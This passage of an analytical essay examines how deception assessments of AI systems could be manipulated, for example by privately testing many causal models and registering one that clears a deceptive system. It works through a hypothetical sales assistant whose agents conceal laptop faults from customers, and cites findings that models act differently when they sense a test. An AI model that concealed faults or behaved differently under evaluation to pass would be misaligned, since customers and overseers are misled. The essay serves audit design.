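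Rheumatoid arthritis has one of the oldest agreed sets of outcomes for trials to measure, which specialists settled on in the early 1990s. It covers tender joints, swollen joints, pain, physical disability, overall ratings by the patient and the doctor, and blood markers of inflammation. Trials lasting a year or more should also include X-rays. Kirkham, Clarke and Williamson reported in 2017 that about four in five completed trials with available results had measured the full set. Guidance from drug regulators recommending similar measures probably encouraged this. In many other conditions, far fewer trials use the agreed set.

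The arthritis set also shows that a standard can leave out something important. Specialists wrote it without patients present. When patients joined later conferences, they said fatigue was one of the worst parts of the disease, and the specialists eventually recommended measuring it in all trials. If developers and auditors alone wrote a standard for deception assessments, they could miss something users care about, such as being misled about whether they are talking to a machine.

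A core outcome set makes it harder to leave out an unwelcome measure, but researchers can still choose which outcome is primary, what to compare the treatment with and how to analyse the data. A standardized variable set for deception would leave similar choices open unless it also fixed the reference policy.

### Defining the question before the method

Drug regulators have a tool that comes closer to filling this gap. In 2019, the International Council for Harmonisation, which coordinates technical rules for medicines across countries, adopted the guideline E9(R1). Under it, trial teams should define an "estimand", a precise description of the treatment effect the trial is meant to estimate, before they choose a statistical method.

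The guideline was written to address a problem with events that happen after treatment starts. Suppose that 100 patients take a new diabetes drug and 100 take a placebo, and doctors give extra medication to anyone whose blood sugar stays too high. On the new drug, 60 patients reach the target, 15 of them with extra medication. On the placebo, 55 reach it, 35 of them with extra medication. If the researchers count everyone who reached the target, the drug helps by 5 percentage points. If they count extra medication as a failure, the success rates are 45% and 20%, and the drug helps by 25 points. Both calculations are valid, but the first measures how patients fare under each treatment policy, and the second measures how many reach the target without extra medication.

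Under the guideline, researchers can also ask what would have happened if extra medication had not been available, use only measurements taken before patients received it, or consider only patients who would not have needed it under either treatment. The first option requires an explicit counterfactual scenario, similar to an intervention in a causal model.

An estimand has five parts, and each has a rough counterpart in the laptop assessment:

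| Part | In the diabetes trial | In the laptop assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments compared | New drug and placebo | The assistant's policy and the reference policy |
| Population | Adults with diabetes | Customers asking about faulty laptops |
| Variable | Whether blood sugar reaches the target | Whether the customer buys |
| Events after the start | Extra medication | The customer learns of the fault elsewhere |
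| Summary | Difference in percentage points | Difference in sales per customer |

In these terms, Model 1 measures what the assistant gained compared with telling the truth, and Model 2 measures what it gained compared with saying nothing. If the plan had to state this comparison in a sentence, a regulator or a customer could decide which one mattered before anyone knew the result. The estimand framework does not determine which comparison to use, so a drug company can still propose the one that makes its product look good, and someone has to be in a position to object.

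### Can a plan make up for a weak theory?

*The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek and colleagues, 2018), the best-known case for registration, distinguishes between predicting a result and explaining it afterwards. Both are useful, but data that suggested an idea can't also provide an independent test of it, and people easily forget whether the idea or the data came first. A dated plan records the order. It also makes the usual statistical tests easier to interpret, because their error rates assume that the researcher did not choose the test after looking at the data.

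Szollosi and colleagues reply, in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), that we can learn about a theory from a statistical test only if the statistical model represents the theory well. If the theory is too vague to say what should be measured, fixing the analysis in advance helps little. They also doubt the more modest claim that writing a plan improves theories by making people think harder. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* (2022) accepts that registration and similar reforms are necessary but argues that a field could make all its findings replicable and still fail to build up knowledge.

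The theory behind deception assessments is weak in exactly the way that worries Szollosi and colleagues, since the formal definition does not specify which reference policy or target proposition to use. This vagueness also gives a motivated assessor much more to exploit, which is a reason to record when the assessor made each choice. The record can show that the assessor did not pick silence as the reference policy after seeing the verdict, but whether silence is a sensible comparison needs a separate argument.

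### What differs when the plan contains a causal model

Randomisation means that trial registries rarely need to require a causal model. If researchers assign patients to a drug or a placebo at random, they can attribute a difference between the groups to the drug without knowing how it acts in the body. Real patients receive the placebo, so everyone can see the comparison. In a deception assessment, the reference policy may never be used with customers, and the assessor may have only a calculation of what it would have earned, based on equations the assessor also chose. A form copied from ClinicalTrials.gov would have a place for the outcome but none for the equations or the arrows between variables.

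The evidence about outcome switching should still apply to choices that resemble outcomes. Naming the target proposition in advance is much like naming a primary outcome, and a reviewer could check it in minutes. There is less reason to be confident that registration would curb motivated choices about things like the abstraction level. An assessor can often work out before registering how such a choice will affect the verdict, and the trials and experiments described above test only whether registration stops people from choosing in response to results.

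Most researchers want a positive result, so a fall in positive results is a plausible sign that registration is working. But in deception assessments, developers and critics also want opposite verdicts. If registration halved the number of "deceptive" verdicts, it could mean that critics had less freedom to make motivated choices or that developers had learned to register causal models that clear them.

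A better test would compare the verdicts of assessors paid by different parties. The closest evidence from medicine is a 2022 study by Oostrom. Brodeur and colleagues cite it as showing that registration requirements reduced bias in favour of sponsors in drug trials. Repeating that test for AI systems would require a registry that records who paid for each assessment as well as what the assessor planned.

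## Can a developer get round registration by testing in private first?

Registration alone cannot stop a developer from testing in private first. A developer can rerun an assessment of its own AI system overnight, register whichever plan gave the verdict it wanted, follow that plan exactly and have no deviations to report. Doing the same with a large heart trial would be impractical, because each attempt takes years and needs new patients.

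*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of about 12 or 13 cents per session in two audits of AI research agents. At that price, the 2,000 conversations in the specimen plan's test of intention would cost about $250. Many of the causal choices can be tested without new conversations, because the assessor can swap the reference policy and recalculate the verdict from the same data.

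Vaccaro discusses an objection from the economist John Horton and colleagues, who doubt that registration has much point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. She replies that registration matters more in these conditions, because cost no longer limits how many experiments researchers can try. She compares these experiments to meta-analyses, which re-analyse published studies at almost no cost and which researchers now commonly register. This is a good argument for some restraint on AI experiments, but it does not show that registration is enough.

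### What a private search is worth

Suppose that 20 causal models are all defensible, and that each has a 10% chance of clearing a given deceptive system, independently of the others. A developer that chooses a model after seeing all 20 verdicts fails only if none of them clears the system, which has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. It therefore succeeds about 88% of the time. Requiring it to register one model before seeing any verdicts lowers its chance to 10%, but if it can first try all 20 in private and then register one that worked, its chance returns to 88%.

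If half of all systems are deceptive and honest ones always pass, 9% of systems cleared under a blindly registered plan would be deceptive, compared with 47% of those cleared after a private search. The second figure is so close to the original 50% that a regulator would learn almost nothing from the clearance.

This calculation assumes that the private verdict repeats in the registered run. If a causal model cleared the system only because of a lucky sample of conversations, it would have the same 10% chance of clearing it on a fresh sample, and private testing would not have helped the developer. Drug trials have some protection because each new trial enrolls new patients, whose results may differ. But a developer can run enough conversations to tell a lucky result from a stable one. Some verdicts, such as the sales assistant's clearance when silence is the reference policy, don't depend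 on which conversations are sampled.

The 20 models are unlikely to be fully independent. If they fell into five families of four, and the models in each family always agreed, the developer would have only five independent chances and would succeed 41% of the time. If all 20 always agreed, trying more than one would not help. But disagreement can help the developer. If exactly two of the 20 cleared any given system, and the pair varied so that each model still had a 10% chance, the search would always succeed.

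Small changes to a model, such as adding a few more conversations, probably won't change the verdict. Replacing truthful reporting with silence, or the whole product with its components, is more likely to change it. A developer would therefore gain most by varying these causal choices, and a critic could do the same to find a model that classifies an honest system as deceptive.

### How far the results can move

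Vaccaro ran a simulation of an anchoring experiment to show how much a result can depend on such choices. Anchoring is the human tendency to let an initial number pull a later estimate towards it. She combined nine language models, three kinds of system prompt, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers to produce 2,430 versions of the experiment. A researcher might reasonably have chosen any of them.

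On her scale, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from strongly negative, meaning the estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could report robust anchoring, none, or the reverse, depending on which results they picked. They could also pick three models from different companies that all showed the human pattern and present their agreement as evidence that the finding generalizes.

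Vaccaro offers this as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models show anchoring. Some of the spread may reflect real differences between models or questions, and some may be chance. She also didn't vary causal models. Someone assessing a single product couldn't switch to another language model, but the remaining choices would still allow 270 versions of the test. Twenty is therefore a low guess at how many options a developer has.

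### Disclosing the trial runs

The simplest remedy is to make assessors report their pilot tests, as Vaccaro's template does. If a developer reports that it tried 20 causal models and registered one of the two that cleared its system, readers can discount the verdict. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), a registered series of machine-learning experiments, follows a stricter rule that any pilot result that influenced the design must appear beside the confirmatory results. The first three registered tests all failed, and the paper reports each failure, so willing researchers can evidently keep such a record.

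A developer with a stake in the verdict also decides what counts as a pilot. The shop has records of ordinary sales conversations, and its engineers have run many more while building the assistant. The shop could use any of these to work out which plan would clear the assistant. Vaccaro accepts that dishonest researchers can lie about their pilots, but argues that a signed record makes lying riskier. That risk will deter a developer only if someone else can discover the runs it didn't report.

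### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a remedy that does not depend on honest disclosure. Researchers may try whatever they like on existing models, then register one procedure and a rule for which future models are eligible. They run the procedure on the first eligible model released afterwards, so they can't tune a prompt to it in advance.

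The protocol was tested on two tasks in which any apparent effect would be false. In the first, language models judged whether AI had written any of 100 peer reviews from 2020. AI had presumably written none of them, because public chatbots were not yet widely available. In the second, the models compared food diaries for 100 pairs of consecutive days to judge on which day the person had eaten less. Nobody had tried to change these people's diets, so the second day should have been the lower one about half the time.

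Thomas and colleagues wrote 11 configurations of prompt and settings, and slanted some towards the false result. A configuration "hacked" a model if the model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. They tried the configurations on 14 existing models, registered the procedure in March 2026, and then ran it on six models released later.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
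|---|---|---|
| Hacks found across the 20 models | 23 | 44 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| Hacks of the last model before registration | 1 | 6 |
| Of these, hacks that failed on the first model after it | 1 | 5 |

The only hack that still worked in the registered test was a plain prompt with the randomness of the model's answers turned up. A researcher who registered the strongest configuration so far, or the one that had worked most often, would still have failed at least 60% of the time. Waiting for a newer model would not have been enough to prevent hacks, because four of the six later models could each be hacked with at least one configuration.

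The 73% failure rate is less impressive when compared with how often a configuration chosen blind would have failed. In the published results for the food diaries, about 24% of all valid combinations of model and configuration crossed the threshold. Hacks that had already worked on one model crossed it on the next 27% of the time, so the private search gave almost no advantage. For the peer reviews, the figures were about 12% and 26%, so the search still helped. The protocol seems to remove much of the benefit of private testing, though the numbers are small and the 53% threshold is low. Only two of the 44 food-diary hacks reached 59%, the level Thomas and colleagues give for ordinary statistical significance.

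A researcher could also register many plans in private and publish only the one that worked. With 20 independent plans, the 88% figure would apply again. Thomas and colleagues reply that one registration site, AsPredicted, blocks near-duplicate plans, and that another, the Open Science Framework, eventually makes every plan public. A check for duplicates might not catch 20 plans with different causal models, so making every plan public looks like the better safeguard.

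The protocol would work less well for deception assessments. The developer of the next model can test it long before anyone else, so the plan would have to be registered before training began, and even then the developer could train the system to pass. Motivated choices would also carry over more easily from one model to the next. A slanted prompt may exploit a quirk of one model, but an assessment that uses silence as the reference policy would probably clear next year's sales assistant as well as this year's. Registering a plan for the next model therefore protects better against tuned wording than against a motivated choice of reference policy.

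### Sealed tests and access logs

An outside body could instead keep the test secret. Machine-learning researchers often hold back some test questions so that nobody can tune a system to them. Vaccaro notes that behavioural experiments on AI agents usually have no held-back questions, because researchers write the prompts specially for each study. For the sales assistant, an outside assessor could choose the laptops and write the customers' messages, and show both to the shop only after the verdict.

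Ning and colleagues describe a detailed version of this arrangement. Their protocol tests whether an AI research agent needed its experiments to reach a result, or whether a similar agent could have reached it without them. In a formal audit, an independent authority would approve the question, hold the sealed test and secure the records before the work began. Each audit would use up part of a fixed allowance for error once it started, even if nobody finished it. A developer that split a 5% allowance evenly across 20 attempts would have 0.25% for each, which would make each attempt harder to pass.

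They also count the whole search as one attempt when an agent makes several attempts and keeps the best, and they give any agent compared with it the same number of tries. A deception registry could likewise treat a developer's 20 private trials and its registered run as a single procedure with an 88% chance of clearing a deceptive system.

No independent authority has yet tested the arrangement. Ning and colleagues ran their audits themselves and state that none produced a formal certificate. Sealing the questions would protect only part of a deception assessment, because the shop could still pick a favourable reference policy without seeing them. The error allowance wouldn't prevent this either, since it limits only lucky results. Besides choosing the questions, the outside body would need to choose the causal model or take it from a standard. It would also need to run the system where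 the developer could not read the questions as they arrived.

Access logs could show how much testing took place, though not whether someone had worked out a verdict on paper without running the system. Ning and colleagues require a log of every attempt, including timeouts and invalid answers. They argue that logs held by an independent party, together with records from the company that supplies the model, could expose missing attempts and substituted models. These checks would work fairly well for detecting private tests by a critic who uses the developer's servers, because the developer would have its own record of the traffic. But a developer testing its own system may hold the only record, and can say that thousands of conversations were routine quality checks.

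### Is the order of events ever clean?

All these remedies depend on a reliable record of the order of events. Recent registered studies of AI systems show that such a record is hard to keep, even for researchers who disclose their problems.

One difficulty is proving when a plan existed. *norregel* (2026), a benchmark of figures in Norwegian law, used a plan that its author saved locally ten seconds before the first log began. The author had promised to publish the list of models before there were any results, but published it after finishing the runs and the analysis, and disclosed this. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) saved one amendment before fitting the models that the amendment covered, but didn't upload it until the next day. For another amendment, it dropped a planned registration with an outside site. Neither study shows signs of cheating,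 but readers have to trust records that the researchers kept themselves.

Amendments can also come after the data they govern. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an AI agent designed and ran the studies under a human author's direction, and a second AI model reviewed every report. One amendment still came after two pilot readings it governed, and another came at the same time as the test items it covered. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) amended its plan three days after registration, and lists deviations that include dropping one of three models and a planned check by human judges. The researchers also found two new kinds of error after registration, and labelled everything they analysed from then on as exploratory.

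Amending the rules after scoring can change the verdict. In one of Ning and colleagues' audits, one of 96 attempts created an extra file in a reserved folder, which made the verdict "inconclusive" under the original rules. After scoring, they decided to treat the file as an ordinary mistake, which changed the verdict to "pass". They report both verdicts and call the new one exploratory. The amendment seems reasonable, but a developer that wanted a pass could make the same argument.

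Disclosure can also be too long to be useful. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) publish 147 timestamped amendments in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*. They acknowledge that they devised their main measure after freezing the plan, and keep the predictions that failed. Few readers will check 147 amendments to find the ones that mattered. A developer that hid its pilots and late changes would present a much tidier record than any of these researchers.

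*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) shows that even wording fixed in advance can leave room for choice. Singh audited published claims that compressed language models perform as well as the originals. Before registering the audit, Singh had collected five of the claims and run two trial comparisons for a related analysis. Singh disclosed this in the registrations and left all 99 results from the two pairs of models in those trials out of the headline figures.

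The harder problem was deciding how large each claim's test should have been. The plan set a margin of two percentage points, but also mentioned "the claim's own margin when it states one". Singh first used two points for every claim and found that 1 of 12 rested on too small a test. Singh then used each source's largest reported difference as its margin, and the count rose to 5. A separate ruling reduced it to 4, which remained the published figure for ten days. Singh eventually concluded that a measured difference is not a margin, and that no source had stated one. The count returned to 1, now out of 11.

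A plan for the sales assistant might likewise name the reference policy as truthful reporting, "or silence where appropriate". A developer that had tested both in private could register that phrase and decide later which one it meant. Having someone else try to carry out the plan before testing starts can catch ambiguous phrases like this. Language-model agents that audited a frozen version of the plan for *norregel* found hypotheses that nobody could test without asking the author to explain them.

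## Is one fixed causal model better than a verdict under many?

An assessor who can't justify choosing truthful reporting over silence as the reference policy could avoid the choice by listing every defensible causal model before testing and reporting the verdict under each. Vaccaro suggests something similar for experiments on AI agents. Researchers would register a set of variants, report every result, and commit in advance to a rule for combining them. A developer would then gain little by privately searching the set for a favourable model, because the report would include the unfavourable ones too.

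### Analysing the data in every reasonable way

In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen et al. (2016) developed a method of this kind for psychology. They re-examined Durante and colleagues' claim that single women are less religious at the fertile point of their cycle, while women in relationships are more religious. The claim was based on two studies, of 275 and 502 women.

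Steegen et al. listed five decisions that turn the women's raw answers into a data set: which days count as fertile, how to predict the next period, who counts as single, whether to exclude women with irregular cycles, and whether to exclude those unsure of their dates. They then listed reasonable options for each decision, many of them from other papers by the original researchers. Combining the options for the first study gave 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 data sets, of which 60 were inconsistent. They ran the original statistical test on each of the remaining 120.

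The result was statistically significant in 7 of the 120. In the second study, which allowed one more way of predicting the next period, it was significant in 88 of 210 (42%).

The method also shows which decisions matter. One answer on the questionnaire was "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or one in a relationship. For social attitudes in the second study, the effect was nearly always significant if these women counted as single, and hardly ever if they counted as being in a relationship. A clearer question would have cut the 120 data sets to 40.

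Pre-registration would not have revealed any of this. As Steegen et al. point out, a registered analysis is still only one of the 120, and readers can't see what the others would have shown.

In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) propose a similar method that ends with a statistical test. The researcher lists every analysis that fits the theory, is statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another. The researcher then runs them all and plots the estimates from lowest to highest, with the choices behind each one marked underneath.

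The main example Simonsohn and colleagues use is a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because people take them less seriously. They found 1,728 reasonable ways to analyse the data. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to twelve more, and most were above zero, but only 37 of the analyses would have supported the original claim. Critics had already published four letters disputing details such as which storms to exclude. In the curve, almost any change to the original analysis made the effect non-significant, so there was no need to decide who was right about those details.

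The last step is to test whether chance could have produced the whole curve. If names make no difference, shuffling them among the storms should make no difference either. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the names and reruns all 1,728 analyses, then counts how often the shuffled data give a curve as striking as the real one. This test allows for the heavy overlap among the analyses.

An assessor could use the same test on the laptop assistant. In the specimen plan, each conversation includes one of two sentences about what the customer wants. The assessor could shuffle the record of which conversation had which sentence, and count how often a shuffled record produces as many findings of intent across all the models as the real one. This would show whether the findings could be luck, but it would not help decide between truthful reporting and silence, because that disagreement isn't about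 luck.

### How much do honest analysts disagree?

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same data on 2,053 players and 3,147 referees and asked whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. The teams answered with odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means that the odds of a red card are twice as high for dark-skinned players. Their estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a significant effect.

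The teams had no obvious stake in the answer. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*, they had also reviewed each other's methods without seeing the results, and could then revise their own. Silberzahn and colleagues found that none of three factors readily explained the differences: the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs, or their colleagues' ratings of each analysis. To support her view that reporting a single analysis hides the uncertainty, Vaccaro also cites a 2020 study by Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues in which many teams analysed the same set of brain scans.

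A good objection to reading the red-card result as evidence that data analysis is arbitrary is that some of the teams had understood the question differently. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) re-examined the project in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*. According to Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, the re-analysis showed that the answers vary much less if one keeps only analyses that plausibly address the same precise question.

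Laptop models 1 and 2 use different reference policies, so we use them to answer different questions. We shouldn't expect the two answers to match, and a difference between them doesn't mean that either is uncertain.

### Turning many verdicts into one

A regulator deciding whether a product may be sold needs a rule for combining the verdicts. The table compares four rules, using invented error rates. The example has 20 models, each of which misclassifies 5% of honest systems as deceptive and, as in the earlier calculation about private trials, 10% of deceptive systems as honest. The models either err independently or fall into five families of four, where all four models in a family always give the same verdict.

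| The system passes if | Honest systems that fail (independent) | Deceptive systems that pass (independent) | Honest systems that fail (families) | Deceptive systems that pass (families) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every model clears it | 64% | Almost none | 23% | Almost none |
| At least one model clears it | Almost none | 88% | Almost none | 41% |
| More than half the models clear it | Almost none | Almost none | 0.1% | 0.9% |
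| One model, drawn by lot, clears it | 5% | 10% | 5% | 10% |

If a system must pass under every causal model, a developer can't get it through by finding one favourable model. But if there are 20 models, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly classifying an honest system as deceptive, that system has about a 64% chance of failing (1 − 0.95²⁰). A critic could also make any system fail by getting one unfavourable model onto the list. If passing under a single model is enough, the developer needs only one favourable model on the list.

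Economists have used a version of the unanimity rule. Simonsohn and colleagues describe Edward Leamer's 1983 proposal to call a relationship robust only if it is significant in every model. If an assessor applied this rule to claims of deception, a single model under which the system was not deceptive would be enough to clear it. Unanimity therefore helps the developer if it is required for a verdict of deception, and the critic if it is required for a verdict of no deception. Choosing between these requirements means deciding which mistake is worse.

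Majority voting looks almost perfect in the table only because the models' mistakes are largely unrelated. If all 20 models always agreed, a majority vote would be no better than using one of them. Majority voting also treats every model as equally good. A vote among the four laptop models would clear the assistant by three to one, even though an experiment could discredit Model 4 and customers may not care about the factory test in Model 3.

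The assessor could give better models more weight. Xavier Sala-i-Martin relaxed Leamer's rule in this way in 1997, requiring only that a weighted average across the models be significant. But an assessor who wanted a particular verdict could choose the weights to favor it. Leaving the weights to experts may not help, since peer ratings of the analyses in the red-card project didn't account for the differences in results.

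If one model is drawn by lot after the developer has submitted the final version of the system, the developer can't know in advance which model will apply. A deceptive system then has the same 10% chance of passing as under a plan that the developer registered blind. However, an unlucky draw could condemn an honest developer, and that verdict would be hard to defend in court.

A count of verdicts shows how likely each verdict would be if one model were chosen by lottery. Steegen et al. suggest a similar reading of p-values: one could average them across a multiverse and treat the result as the p-value of a hypothetical registered study whose analysis was picked at random. If 5 of 20 models return "deceptive", a random draw has a 25% chance of producing that verdict, but this isn't the probability that the system is deceptive. Rohrer and colleagues warn that readers easily confuse the two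 and assume that the most common result is the most likely to be true.

### Who decides which models count?

All these rules require someone to write a list of models. Simonsohn and colleagues accept that competent researchers often disagree about which analyses are valid, and they expect their method to clarify such debates rather than end them.

For example, Rohrer and colleagues recount a dispute about teenagers and technology. In 2019, Orben and Przybylski used specification curves on three data sets and concluded that any link between digital technology and teenagers' well-being was small. Twenge and colleagues doubted some of their choices and in 2022 ran their own specification curve on the same data sets, looking specifically at girls and social media. They concluded that there was a substantial negative link. Both teams reported a large set of analyses, but the sets differed.

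In a deception assessment, either side could change the count without running new conversations. Suppose the list for the laptop assistant combines two reference policies (truthful reporting and silence), two target propositions ("this laptop is sound" and "this laptop passed the factory test") and two abstraction levels (the whole product and its separate components). Of the eight combinations, only the one with truthful reporting, "this laptop is sound" and the whole product gives the verdict "deceptive".

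The developer could then add two more propositions that customers believe and that are true of every unit, such as "this laptop comes with a charger". This would double the number of models and cut the share of "deceptive" verdicts from 13% to 6%. A critic could instead add two reference policies that earn nothing, such as turning every customer away, which would raise the share to 19%. Either side could easily describe its additions as thoroughness.

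Simonsohn and colleagues' ban on redundant analyses would remove some of this padding, as would the requirement that customers inferred the target proposition from the assistant's message. But a large set of analyses is hard to check. Steegen et al. used 120 and 210 data sets, and some later multiverses have contained billions of analyses. Rohrer and colleagues point out that criticising even one analysis takes effort, and that criticising hundreds may be impossible because each can have its own faults.

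One way to keep a single party from controlling the list is to crowdsource it. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis Decisions* (2025) proposes this because researchers can add or omit analyses selectively even in a multiverse. Crowdsourcing might work for sales assistants, where many people could suggest sensible comparisons, but it would be harder for a closed system whose workings only the developer knows.

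Another option is to let the developer and a critic each nominate models and challenge the other's, like the opposing lawyers Halpern and Hitchcock describe. This would expose some bad models. The critic could demand the experiment that discredits Model 4, in which the engineers refit the scorer to customers who respond differently. The developer could show that no customer had inferred anything about battery life.

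But if neither side could remove the other's models, the result would be worthless. The shop would nominate silence, and the critic would nominate turning customers away, together with a proposition that many customers get wrong. The deceptive assistant would be judged deceptive under one model and not deceptive under the other, but so would an assistant that honestly reported every fault.

One remedy is to have a neutral referee choose one of the two nominated models without altering it. Arbitrators in American baseball choose this way between the salary a player asks for and the one the club offers. Each side would have some reason to be moderate, because an extreme model would risk losing to a more reasonable one. The method still needs a critic with enough information to draw up a serious alternative and a referee who can recognise one.

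### What to fix and what to vary

The best argument for a single standardized model is that people can use its verdicts. If every AI sales assistant faces the same test, a shop can compare two products, and a regulator can compare this year's version with last year's. A law against deceptive systems also needs a threshold that companies can understand before they build anything. It would be hard to tell a company that its product is illegal because 11 of 20 models returned "deceptive", especially if adding three more models would have reversed the result. With a single model, critics also have only one set of assumptions to examine.

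A poorly chosen standard would produce the same mistake in every assessment, and nothing in the reports would reveal it. A report covering many models would show that the finding against the laptop assistant disappears when the comparison is silence. Readers could then ask whether silence was a fair comparison. Steegen et al. think that if defensible choices lead to conflicting results and nobody has a strong argument for one choice over the others, researchers should reserve judgement and work on better theory or measurement. In a deception assessment, reserving judgement would mean a verdict of "not assessable".

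The two approaches conflict much less if the assessor separates choices about the question from choices about how to measure the answer. The reference policy, the target proposition and the abstraction level largely define the question. Tallying verdicts across different versions of them mixes several questions together, the fault Auspurg and Brüderl found in the red-card project. Where a verdict has legal consequences, a standard should fix these three choices.

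Choices such as the wording of a prompt are different, because they shouldn't affect the answer but often do. In Shkolnikov's experiment with Gemma, positively framed questions produced an effect well above the specimen plan's 10-point threshold, and negatively framed ones produced an effect below it. An assessor who registered a single wording could therefore have determined the verdict by accident.

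A better plan for the laptop assistant would keep the specimen's question and vary its measurement. For example, it could use three wordings of the customer sentences, two sampling settings and three thresholds (5, 10 and 15 points), which makes 18 versions. The assessor could register a rule that the verdict is "not assessable" unless at least 16 versions agree. These numbers are illustrative. A 65-point difference like the one imagined earlier would pass if it held across the wordings and settings, while a 12-point difference probably would not.

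Varying the question as well makes sense when no penalty depends on the answer. A developer's own safety team might run dozens of causal models before release and investigate any that returned "deceptive", since a false alarm would take only some staff time. A body writing a standard could also run many models on existing products to find out which choices change the verdict, and concentrate on writing rules for those.

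## What happens when a system does not fit the fixed variables?

The specimen plan for the laptop assistant assumes a single system that reads a stock record, writes a message and starts each conversation from scratch. Many AI products no longer work this way. An assessor who applies the fixed variables to a newer design may find that some entries have several possible meanings, and can then pick whichever suits the client.

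### One assistant or three?

Anthropic's Research feature, for example, uses a lead agent that splits a question among several agents and combines what they find. Suppose the shop rebuilds its assistant as three agents with a shared memory. An inspector reads the stock record and writes a note about each laptop. A writer reads the note and answers the customer. A coach studies the sales figures and leaves tips for the inspector. The coach earns 1 point per sale, while the inspector earns points for following the tips and the writer earns points for agreeing with the note.

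After a few weeks, the coach leaves the tip "keep notes positive", and the inspector stops mentioning faults. The writer finds no faults listed in the notes and tells every customer that the laptop is sound. Sales rise from 0.8 to 1.0 per customer, and one buyer in five takes home a faulty laptop, as with the original assistant.

The plan's entry for the system's decision now has three candidates. The writer speaks to the customer, but it would have reported any fault that the note mentioned. Under the behavioural test it believes that the laptop is sound, so it made an honest error. The inspector saw the fault, but no path runs from the purchase to its points, so it did not intend the sale. The coach did intend the sale, because it would have earned only 0.8 without the tip. It has never seen a laptop and has no belief about any of them, but the definition requires only that the deceiver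 not believe the claim, so the coach counts as deceiving the customers.

An assessor who registered only the writer as the system would conclude "not deceptive", while one who registered the whole product would apply Model 1 and conclude "deceptive". A standard for such products needs a rule that defines the system's boundary. The rule could treat everything the developer runs that affects the message as one system, including anything that adjusts the other parts over time.

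### When did the system hold the belief?

ChatGPT and similar products can carry information from one conversation into later ones, so a plan also has to specify when the system held a belief. Suppose the stock record lists a laptop as having no faults on Monday, and the assistant saves this to memory. A technician finds a fault on Wednesday and corrects the record. On Friday, the assistant tells a customer that the laptop has no faults. This is an honest mistake if the assistant relied on Monday's note, but it is concealment if the assistant read the correction and kept the old note because it helps sales.

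The specimen plan can't distinguish these cases because it tests belief by editing the stock record, and in both cases the edit would leave the message unchanged. The plan therefore needs separate variables for what the record showed, when the assistant last read it, and what the memory held when the assistant wrote the message. The assessor could then check whether the assistant saves corrections that help sales more readily than corrections that hurt them.

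Memory also undermines the assumption that conversations are independent. The specimen plan runs 1,000 conversations with each of its two sentences and treats them all as independent. If they came in 100 batches of ten, and every conversation in a batch gave the same answer because of a shared memory, the assessor would have only 100 independent results for each sentence, and the confidence interval could extend 14 points on either side of the measured difference instead of 4.4. Restoring a registered copy of the memory before each conversation would solve this, but the assessor would miss habits that build up over weeks. Using copies from several stages of real use would help detect those habits.

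### What can the assessor read or change?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and assessors can learn a lot by editing it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI's o3. When experimenters removed reasoning in which o3 speculated that it was being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

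But models don't write down everything that affects their answers. Apollo Research cites an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview that found unwritten signs that the model recognized a test 6.5% of the time, and written signs 0.8% of the time. A plan that tested belief by searching the assistant's written reasoning for the fault would clear an assistant that never mentioned it. Some of the plan's admissible interventions would also be useless, because evaluators can't delete a sentence that the model didn't write. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's activations as well as its raw written reasoning. Any finding based on the activations would depend on an alignment map, which evaluators would have considerable freedom to choose.

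A plan that relies on activations may not fit networks other than transformers. An entry such as "layer 20, at the word 'faulty'" depends on the model keeping a separate state for that word and using it directly when processing later words, as a transformer does. IBM's Granite 4.0 language models combine transformer layers with Mamba layers, which compress the preceding text into a running summary of fixed size. In the Mamba layers, information about "faulty" is available at later words only through this summary, where it is mixed with information about the rest of the text. An alignment map can still exist, because causal abstraction applies to any network, but the registered position may no longer isolate the same information.

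Some products even switch networks from case to case. Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease, from CT scans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version of Fibresolve combines a transformer with an older convolutional network, which examines images through small local filters. If a patient's lung-function result is missing, the program uses only the older network. This happened for 29 of 300 patients, and a plan to measure a transformer layer could not have been carried out for them.

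### Can the assessor ignore the internals?

One response is to define every variable by the system's inputs, its outputs and what the recipient does, so that the definitions can apply to any architecture. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues also put behaviour first when they audit safety claims in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), because outsiders can usually observe behaviour and because the claims concern what a model does.

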